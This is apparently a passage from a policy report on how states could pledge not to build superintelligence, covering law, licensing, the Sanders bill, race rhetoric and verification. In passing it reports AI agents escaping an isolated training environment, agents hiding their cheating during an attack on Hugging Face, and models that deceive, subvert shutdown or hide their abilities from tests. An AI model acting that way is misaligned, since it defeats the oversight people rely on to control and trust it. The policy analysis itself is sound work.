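Meta and Microsoft use the word "superintelligence" more loosely. Mark Zuckerberg promised in a July 2025 letter to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, by which he seemed to mean an assistant that helps people pursue their own goals. Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman to pursue "humanist superintelligence", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. Suleyman has described systems aimed at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis,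 which the model definition would allow. THE Journal's "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (September 2026) reported that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability and requires models to accept shutdown. Microsoft could probably accept a pledge that would force Safe Superintelligence to close.

A regulator should pay more attention to what a company trains than to what it calls its laboratory, because any of these companies could drop the word "superintelligence" from its website once a ban took effect.

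### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

The International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility set out when a state is responsible for a breach of international law. They apply only if the pledge is legally binding, but a government defending a political pledge would probably use the same arguments.

A state is responsible for its organs, such as its ministries and army (Article 4), and for bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private company that runs a prison (Article 5). It is also responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), and for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own (Article 11). A company that trains a superintelligence on its own initiative fits none of these categories.

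The legal test for "control" is hard to meet. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it refused to treat the rebels' abuses as American acts because the United States did not have effective control of the operations in which they happened. By that standard, a research grant or a defence contract would not make a company's work on superintelligence an act of the state. State ownership of the company is not enough by itself either.

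A state could become responsible for a company's actions after the fact. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going, and the International Court of Justice held that this had made it an act of the Iranian state. A president might similarly make the state responsible for a company's superintelligence by taking it over and declaring it a national asset, but congratulating the company would probably not be enough.

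A promise that "the state will not build superintelligence" covers government laboratories and little else. In the second clause of the model definition, the state therefore promises not to *allow* anyone in its jurisdiction to build it. If a company builds it anyway, the state has broken its promise by failing to prevent this, and nobody needs to show that the company was acting for the government.

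The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is a good precedent. It makes states responsible for national activities in space whether a government agency or a private company carries them out, and requires states to authorise and continually supervise the private ones. This is partly why SpaceX needs a licence to launch a rocket.

### Public money, contracts and data centres

A state that bans companies from building superintelligence can still help them get close to building it. In January 2025, Donald Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion of mostly private money on data centres for OpenAI. That July, the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Governments also supply land, tax breaks and grid connections.

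None of this support would breach the pledge, since the same data centre can run a hospital's software or train a prohibited system. But a rival would reasonably doubt a government's promise of restraint if that government had paid for such a data centre. The state should require any company that receives such support to declare that it is not developing a prohibited system, open its records to the national authority, and repay the money if the declaration was false.

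The condition would influence companies more if it were attached to land and power than to contracts, because a company spending tens of billions of dollars a year needs electricity for its data centres but can do without $200 million from the Defense Department.

In March 2026 Sanders also introduced a blunter bill, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI (U.S. Congress, 2026). This would put pressure on Congress, because a very large industry would want a safety law. It would also block new data centres that have nothing to do with frontier AI, while leaving companies free to use the data centres they already have.

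### Licences, compute limits, liability and market exclusion

A licence is the most direct tool. Anyone who wants to train a model above the limits in the pledge's annex would have to apply first, and the authority could refuse. Licensing has to start well below superintelligence because nobody can reliably predict what a training run will produce. OpenAI's founders argued in 2023, by contrast, that projects below superintelligence should not need licences or audits, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*.

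A licensing authority may also face a diplomatic objection. According to Forkast, on 1–2 September 2026 all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI. A G20 member could avoid the objection by giving the job to an existing body. Two proposals in the US Senate would use the Energy Department, which already runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. One, a draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in the department's evaluation programme and hand over information on request.

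The other is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which has been before the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to CongressDocket, a site that tracks bills. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that this threshold is too high. The minimum fine is also too low to deter a company that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives it as $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is less than a thousandth of the Stargate budget.

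As explained earlier, compute limits work best as the trigger for a licence. They also let the authority regulate cloud companies, because most developers rent at least some of their computers. A cloud company that must check a customer's licence before starting a very large job has much less reason to cheat than the customer does.

Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, and the Office of Sen. Blackburn has proposed it for AI developers. It is a good tool for ordinary harm and a poor one for superintelligence, because no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a company with $500 billion of assets runs a 1% risk of doing $100 trillion of damage:

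expected damage = 0.01 × $100 trillion = $1 trillion

expected payment = 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

The company would bear half of one percent of the cost it imposes on everyone else. If the damage were human extinction, no court would be left to order the payment. The state should instead punish the breach, whether or not harm follows, and should punish the executives who authorised it, because a fine falls mostly on shareholders.

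The main option for a country with many customers but no leading developer is to exclude companies from its market. The European Union could refuse to let a company sell anything in Europe if it was building a prohibited system anywhere. That would put strong pressure on Microsoft or Google, but it would hardly affect a company like Safe Superintelligence, whose plan was to sell nothing until it had finished, or one that wanted to use a superintelligence privately to trade shares or design weapons.

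The licence is the most important tool for a state with a frontier developer, and it needs to be backed by the power to halt a training run immediately and by criminal penalties for executives. The other tools mainly help the state reach companies outside its borders.

### The Sanders bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most complete attempt so far to write such rules into law. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September.

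According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban building or deploying any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably meet that description. The later wording is better, though "most" is still looser than "essentially all".

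The bill also addresses "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a system's capacity to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems that display them, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is strong if the traits are enough for a ban, because current models do sometimes deceive people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating in the Hugging Face attack. The objection mostly disappears if the traits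 only trigger an inspection, so a drafter who borrows the list should use it to trigger inspections.

The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same threshold that Anthropic has proposed to regulators. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. This is a poor condition for ending the pause because it doesn't depend on whether the systems can be reliably controlled. Depending on their view of AI, a president could prolong the pause for years by leaving one post empty, or end it quickly by filling every post and issuing lenient rules. The permanent ban on superintelligence would remain in either case.

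After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, Stan reports. The company would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. Requiring a plan is more valuable than requiring final approval, provided that the department can reject the plan, because the plan comes before the system exists. A board of experts would provide scientific and technical advice.

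The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles. Sanders and Casar would also have it supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built. The last duty is strange because the department could carry it out only if people still had some control over the system. It might still help with a system that nobody had switched on yet.

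People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. These penalties would worry an executive far more than a daily fine. The bill would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls.

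If it passed, the bill would do most of what a pledge needs to bind American companies, but it will almost certainly not pass this year. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

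The bill attracted support from people inside the industry. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks an "existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely outcome of the current path. But some people who worry about AI were unconvinced. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, would accept a temporary pause, perhaps even one lasting several years. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he explains why he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. A conditional pledge would answer his objection to permanence.

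American states could act before Congress does. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that they have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens. California cannot make a national pledge, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, so a Californian licence would cover more leading developers than a law in any country except the United States or China.

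### Whether company promises could do the job

Legislation would be unnecessary if the companies held themselves back, but *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that none has taken meaningful steps to keep its promises to do so. If the technology outran their safeguards, Meta had said it would "stop development", OpenAI that it would "halt further development", and Anthropic that it would "pause the scaling" of its models or delay their release.

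That complaint dates from 3 September, and the companies have done more since. In mid-September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made the commitments discussed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but added that pacing AI does not mean stopping innovation.

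OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped the isolated environment where the company was training it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying it did so "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

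These halts are real sacrifices in an industry where a few weeks matter, but they are short, and each company decided for itself when to stop. A longer halt would be harder for any of them to make alone. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Amodei took a similar position on a slowdown in February, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. If they mean it, a law that stops every domestic company on the same day would meet part of their condition, and the pledge is an attempt to get other countries to stop too.

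OpenAI said on 30 November that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, which goes further than any of these promises. Governments should welcome this statement but not rely on it. OpenAI supports perplexity as a shared measure, but the measure would not restrict companies without a numerical limit. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

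The central sentence is also less restrictive than it sounds. Altman and Brockman say only that they would prefer no superintelligence to one that takes control away from humanity. They clearly hope that OpenAI will build one and that people will stay in control, and they do not promise to wait until anyone outside the company agrees that this is possible. "Humanity's control over its own future" is also a vague standard, and a company that could not switch off one of its systems might still claim to meet it.

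Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, considers OpenAI's two proposed principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right that the principles impose no limits in practice until the companies agree on a first threshold and let outsiders enforce it. If they do both, his criticism is too harsh.

The statement could also change. *Our principles* says that OpenAI expects to have to work with governments at times to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but it also reserves the company's right to change its principles if it explains when, how and why. That is a reasonable policy for a company, but another government cannot plan its defence around it. The pledging state could make the statement binding by writing it into OpenAI's licence. OpenAI would have little reason to object, because it already says every laboratory should be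 willing to do what the licence would require.

### Two lawsuits in opposite directions

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for the slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors ("Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown", Associated Press, September 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

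The subscribers will have to prove that there was an agreement, and public statements by several executives that they favour caution do not obviously amount to one. But if the subscribers do prove an agreement, good intentions would not excuse it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price, and refused to consider the engineers' argument that competition would make buildings less safe. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

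A national ban removes most of this risk, because a company that stops training to comply with a statute has not conspired with anyone. This gives companies that want to slow down a good reason to lobby for the law.

The second suit seeks the reverse, a block on further development of the most advanced models. Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed it in San Francisco on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development" (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

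The suit may be more useful for the documents it forces the companies to disclose than as a way to stop superintelligence. Private plaintiffs under California's main unfair-competition law must show that they themselves have lost money or property, which is hard when the harm lies in the future. A judge who ruled for them would still have to define which models to stop, without a regulator's staff, and the order would bind only the five defendants.

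### Companies that move abroad

A British pledge would be especially vulnerable to companies relocating. If Britain outlawed work on superintelligence, Google DeepMind could transfer the relevant researchers from London to its parent company in California, and Britain would lose them without stopping the work. An American company has fewer good places to go because it needs an enormous supply of chips and electricity as well as people, though it could easily move a frontier model's trained weights, which fit on a few hard drives.

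A state can apply its ban to its citizens and companies abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to apply their criminal law to their own nationals anywhere in the world. In the U.S. Congress, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would prohibit US persons from advancing AI capabilities within China. The bill is meant to keep America ahead, but a pledging state could use the same kind of law to stop its citizens and companies from pursuing superintelligence abroad. Such a law would not cover foreign employees, who make up a large share of most laboratories, and it would be hard to enforce in a country that welcomed those laboratories.

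A clause that put these rules together might read:

> (1) Nobody in [State], and no citizen or company of [State] anywhere, may develop, buy or operate a prohibited system, or knowingly supply money, computing power or staff to a project that aims to build one. (2) No public body may give money, land, power or contracts to a frontier developer unless the developer declares that it has no such project and opens its records to the national authority. (3) Anyone who trains or runs AI above the limits in the annex needs a licence. The authority may halt the work immediately, and the developer may appeal while the work is stopped. (4) A director or employee who knowingly authorises a breach commits a crime. (5) A company that breaches this clause abroad may not sell any AI product or service in [State]. (6) Paragraph (1) does not apply to a system that has received every approval required to end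 the pledge.

The sixth part belongs only in a conditional pledge. For Britain, the fifth part would have the most effect, because Google would have to weigh the British market against one research project. A superintelligence might well be worth more to Google than that market, so Britain would need other countries to copy the fifth part.

### Whether competition keeps power dispersed

Companies have a principled objection to this as well as a commercial one. OpenAI argues that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", and its *Built for broad benefit* describes the safer future as one in which power is broadly distributed. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported that Altman said in August he feared control of AI could end up with a handful of companies or people. On this view, a government that shuts down private laboratories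 removes the main check on whoever is left, including itself.

The fear is reasonable, particularly if the government exempts its own military. A pledge that stopped OpenAI but let the Defense Department build a superintelligence in secret would be worse than no pledge, so the clause has to bind public bodies on the same terms. Licensing can also entrench the largest companies, which can afford the legal costs.

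But competition disperses power only while the competitors stay close. If AI takes over the research, a laboratory three months ahead might pull away, and the race would then have produced the monopoly it was supposed to prevent. If nobody can control the systems, the number of companies that own them makes little difference, because the systems will hold the power. A ban that applies equally to everyone still lets companies compete on everything below superintelligence.

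The objection is strongest when a conditional pledge ends. If the certifier approves one company's application, that company will be allowed to build the most powerful technology in the world while its competitors wait for their own hearings. Before it votes, the legislature should decide who may use the system, on what terms, and how much of it the company may keep to itself.

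## Reconciling the pledge with national strategies to win an AI race

A government can pass every law that a pledge requires and still undermine the pledge by publishing a strategy to win an AI race. Foreign officials will read both documents, and because the strategy comes with a budget, they will probably believe it over the pledge if the two conflict.

### The race in official texts

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover. Its three signatories, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, open by describing a race for "global dominance", which they compare to the space race, and call the plan a "roadmap to victory". In the White House (2025) announcement, Rubio called winning "non-negotiable".

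The plan never mentions superintelligence or AGI. It predicts that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits, so it mostly covers permits, power lines, chips, exports and hospitals' slow adoption of AI. But it also says that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and a superintelligence would be more powerful than any other AI system.

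Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", and claimed a large lead over China (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*). Other leaders kept saying "artificial intelligence" (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Trump's government uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so he was probably restating the Action Plan's message, but a foreign official could easily take his sentence as a promise to build superintelligence first.

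In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what the pledge would forbid. The recommendation is not binding, but a president who made the pledge would have to reject it openly.

China's State Council set a goal in 2017 of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. More recent targets focus on use, with the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aiming for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in July 2025, three days after the American plan, calls for safe and controllable AI, help for developing countries and a central role for the UN, but it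 does not rule out building any system.

Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") on 16 November 2026. Qing (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that AI might develop unexpected goals during an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid self-improvement, and that this could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, as quoted in "Trump on superintelligence" (LessWrong, November 2026). Qiushi repeated the passage eleven days later in an extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

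Qing's remedies are much milder than the diagnosis. Qing calls for red lines and human control of AI, but renounces nothing. Qing blames mistrust on unnamed countries that impose export controls, and suggests governments start with uncontroversial work such as disaster relief and public health. If China followed that order, a promise about superintelligence would come near the end.

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 aims more modestly to make the country "an AI maker, not an AI taker". It proposes a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030 and a new unit to secure a British stake in frontier AI. Electricity has been a bigger obstacle to such plans than any safety rule. According to Zhou's (2026) essay on AI and world order, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, OpenAI suspended a large data centre project in north-east England in April 2026. The company cited power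 prices about four times those in the United States and waits of three to eight years for a grid connection.

### Three different goals

The word "race" covers three goals that a drafter should keep separate. The first is wide adoption, which means getting as many firms, hospitals and offices as possible to use AI. Many countries can succeed at this together. The second is military advantage, which is relative because an army benefits from being better than its opponents, but armies compete in many fields at once. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, predicted "many AI arms races" because AI is a general technology, more like electricity than a weapon. The third is being first to superintelligence. Only this goal resembles an ordinary race, with one finish and perhaps one winner, and it is the only one the pledge asks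 a state to give up.

| Text | Wide adoption | Military advantage | First to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commission's recommendation, November 2024 | Secondary | Yes | Yes, under the name AGI |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes, most of the plan | Yes, explicitly | Not named, but wants the "most powerful" systems |
| Trump's UN speech, September 2026 | Yes, as economic growth | Unclear | Unclear, because he uses the term for all AI |
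| China's 2017 plan | Yes | Yes | Not named, but wants world leadership by 2030 |
| China's AI Plus policy, August 2025 | Yes, with numerical targets | No | No |
| China's global governance plan, July 2025 | Yes, especially in poorer countries | No | No |
| Qiushi essay, November 2026 | Yes | No, warns of escalation | No, warns of loss of control |
| Britain's plan, January 2025 | Yes, the main aim | Barely | No, but wants a stake in frontier companies |

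The goals overlap in practice. Revenue from ordinary customers pays for the next frontier model, and a defence ministry that wants the best planning software will dislike any limit on how capable it can be. Even so, a government can give up the third goal and keep nearly everything it wants from the other two.

### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

Americans who oppose restraint often say that China is racing to build superintelligence and would carry on regardless. Some of the evidence supports them. Alibaba's chief executive has named superintelligence as his company's ultimate goal. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean AGI or only general-purpose AI. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, argues that great powers must always stay in the first rank of technology. Chinese companies are also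 good at building AI. Zhou reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking, and that the gap with the United States is still narrowing.

The evidence on the other side comes mainly from what the Chinese state measures and permits. It sets targets for AI adoption, but none of the plans above sets one for superintelligence. It has also let leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A state protecting a decisive lead would be unlikely to allow this, although publishing weights makes sense for a company that is behind and wants customers. Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, looked for Chinese counterparts to the essays in which American laboratory heads describe superintelligence and its dangers, and concluded that China "pragmatically ships" products instead.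 This is weaker evidence, because Chinese executives have good reasons to be careful about what they publish.

An opinion article from the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet, compares the belief that China wants superintelligence to the domino theory, which helped draw the United States into Vietnam. It argues that neither the White House nor the Politburo believes in superintelligence the way AI executives do. Public documents support this view better than they support the claim that the two countries are in a race to build superintelligence. However, they would not reveal a secret programme, and a government can change its mind quickly once a rival seems close to building it.

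On balance, some Chinese companies are trying to build superintelligence, while the Chinese state mostly wants AI in every factory and office. But a state that promotes ever more general models and forbids nothing could end up with a superintelligence without ever deciding to build one. The same is true of the United States. China would therefore have to decide not to build superintelligence, and it is not obvious that it will. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"; Zhong, 2026), published on Qiushi's website after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, insisted that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer to the risk.

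The economics blogger Noah Smith argued in September that somebody needed to make China "properly scared" (Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). The Qiushi essay published two months later suggests that some people in the party are already scared.

### How the framing obstructs a pledge

Describing AI development as a race makes any country that slows down look like it is losing. A minister who proposes that her country stop short of superintelligence then has to explain why she wants to lose, even if she thinks that nobody could survive winning. According to *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026), Trump told the UN that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution. A pledge would leave most of that growth alone, but the word "stifle" blurs the difference between a limit on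 superintelligence and broader limits on AI.

The race framing also understates competitors' freedom to slow down. The day after Trump's speech, OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Security Council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that his statement undercuts the industry's usual claim that it cannot leave the race.

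The Action Plan argues that American companies must be free of "bureaucratic red tape" for the country to keep its lead. So it tells agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI development, and to consider withholding AI funds from states whose rules are too burdensome. The pledge needs a licence for large training runs, which is the sort of rule that an official following these instructions would look to repeal. The same argument supports quicker environmental permits for data centres and the use of federal land to build them.

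Finally, boasts about winning the AI race give rivals something to quote. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) still opened with the remark, though Russia has never had a leading AI developer. People will probably quote Trump's "whoever wins super intelligence wins" for as long. Zhong has already cited the Hugging Face attack as proof that America's market-first approach lets AI get out of control. A Chinese official could dismiss an American pledge just by quoting Trump's sentence next to it.

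### Research on race rhetoric

Academic study of this problem largely began with Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's short 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which presents an argument rather than empirical results. They separate the dangers of talking about a race from those of an actual race and of somebody winning it. Talk alone can spread fear, discourage the slow, cooperative thinking that safe AI requires, and start the race it describes. An actual race rewards developers who cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also discuss other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

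*Killer Apps* applied similar reasoning to defence policy, arguing that falling behind was less dangerous for countries than believing they were in a race, because that belief would push them all to deploy unsafe systems.

In *Mainframes* (2020), Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University examined more than 4,000 English-language articles published over seven years. The number of articles that framed AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell. Race rhetoric was therefore less dominant in the press than its critics feared, at least before ChatGPT. The study did not measure how officials talked or whether the articles influenced them.

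In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su and Jia (2025), scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, examine the comparisons behind the rhetoric. Their method is also conceptual, and they identify two mistakes. One is to treat AI like nuclear technology because both are disruptive, although the two work very differently. The other is to see competition between the United States and China as a new Cold War, which oversimplifies the world and ignores everyone else. The Action Plan's comparison with the space race has a similar fault, because the Moon was a single destination and "AI" is not. The warning also applies to advocates of a pledge, who borrow most of their precedents from nuclear diplomacy.

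None of these studies tests whether race rhetoric makes a government reject a limit it would otherwise accept. This effect is plausible, and the Action Plan's instructions on regulation are consistent with it, but officials who already opposed regulation may have used the race as a convenient justification.

### The argument from keeping a lead

The best argument for racing is about safety. A careful country that is well ahead has time to stop and make its systems controllable before anyone catches up, while a country level with its rival does not. The White House makes the related argument that risks in American models probably show what adversaries will soon have, so the leader can prepare its defences first, which is plainly true of hacking. And if a hostile government built a superintelligence it could control, it might dominate everyone else permanently.

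A lead buys only as much safety as the leader spends it on, however. Suppose that American companies are nine months ahead of China and would use a third of that time to work on control:

time spent on control = 1/3 × 9 months = 3 months

If the companies would spend only a third of their lead on control, doubling the lead from nine months to 18 would add three months of that work, at enormous cost. Persuading them to spend the full nine months on control would add six months and cost less. Treating AI development as a race makes them harder to persuade, because using up the lead looks like wasting it.

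American companies also can't use the national lead by acting alone. A company whose closest competitor is another San Francisco company two weeks behind has only two weeks to spare, however far behind China is. A law that stopped all American companies at the same point would let them use the full nine months of the national lead. So someone who sincerely wants a lead to gain time for safety has a good reason to support a pledge with a lifting condition, which commits the country to using that time.

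Even a nine-month lead may be far too short. If learning to control a superintelligence takes three years, the lead runs out after a quarter of that time, and the leader then has to choose between building something it cannot control and hoping that its rival holds back. Racing faster in the meantime forces that choice sooner and makes the rival less likely to hold back.

The fear of a hostile winner depends on whether that winner could control what it built. *Competition alone won't secure the future of AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, makes the usual reply that countries are racing to build advanced AI though nobody knows how to control it. If that remains true, neither China nor the United States would gain anything by finishing first. But if China learned to control superintelligence and the United States had pledged to wait, the pledge could be a disaster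 for the United States. Even the amended version of the third sample pledge only reduces this danger.

### Rewriting a strategy

A government that does make the pledge has to change its strategy to match. The Action Plan's first policy chapter begins with the demand for the world's most powerful AI. Its authors add that America must also lead in applying AI, and that the federal government should help private companies to innovate. The same passage could read:

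> America will lead the world in putting AI to work in its factories, hospitals, laboratories and armed forces. We will compete to build the most useful AI that people can reliably direct, correct and stop. We will not build a prohibited system, or allow anyone in our jurisdiction to build one, unless the certifier and Congress have approved it. Within that limit, the federal government will help private companies compete as hard as they like.

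The main change replaces "most powerful" with "most useful AI that people can reliably direct, correct and stop", so that the country is no longer committed to matching whatever a rival builds, including a superintelligence. The first sentence still mentions the armed forces because a pledge that seemed to disarm them would fail in Congress, but the third sentence binds them too.

By a rough count, four of the 30 policy sections in America's AI Action Plan would need new wording. The section on red tape would have to exempt the pledge's licences, and the one on open models would have to bar developers from publishing weights that others could easily turn into a prohibited system. The section on new scientific breakthroughs would have to keep people in charge of the research, and the one on military adoption would have to repeat the ban. The chapters on electricity, chip factories, worker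 training and exports could stay almost unchanged. Trump's opening call for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance would have to go, because no country can guarantee that and also promise to delay building superintelligence.

The rewritten plan would still give up the assurance that America will be first at everything, though the economic cost may be smaller than it sounds. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared three industrial revolutions and argued that the countries that gained most were those that spread general-purpose technologies widely, not always those that invented them. None of his cases involved a technology that could do all the inventing itself, so they are stronger evidence for competing on adoption than for ignoring a rival's superintelligence.

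China would need to add less. The People's Daily article on building safe and controllable AI, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (1 December 2026), already treats safety and control as an increasingly important precondition for developing AI well, and Qing's essay already calls for red lines. Neither text names a system that China would refuse to build, but a sentence doing so would be consistent with both. Britain could keep its slogan, since a country can be an AI maker without making superintelligence.

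## Checking that the pledge is kept and responding to a breach

Once a state's strategy and pledge agree on paper, foreign officials will want to know whether its laboratories are complying with the pledge. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense only for a state that is confident its rival is constrained too. A government can keep its own pledge without that confidence, but it will struggle to persuade other states to make the same pledge if they can't check whether it is keeping its own.

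### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are the easiest thing to find because, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it is hard to hide the chillers that stop billions of dollars of equipment from overheating. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips need 29 days to perform 10^25 operations, the initial cap in the model pledge's annex, so a site just big enough to detect reliably could break the cap in a month. This match is lucky and will disappear as algorithms improve and the cap falls, because smaller sites will then be able to break it just as quickly.

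Finding a data centre does not reveal who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page estimates that one site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of power for computing and the capacity of 199,000 H100s, but it labels the identification of Google DeepMind as the user speculative. A site's purpose can also change. Meta's Prometheus began in 2017 as a conventional data centre and switched to frontier AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

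Sales records are a much better guide to who owns chips than to where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but has traced only 15% of them to specific buildings.

| Sign | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and customs records | Who bought how many chips | Smuggled chips, and who rents the rest |
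| Satellite images and power use | Large sites and their rough capacity | Sites under about 10 megawatts, and what the chips are doing |
| Declared training runs | Size, method and purpose of each run | Runs that nobody declares |
| Reports from staff | Secret projects and who makes the decisions | Projects with few or very loyal staff |
| Published test results | Abilities of released models | Unreleased models, and models that hide what they can do |

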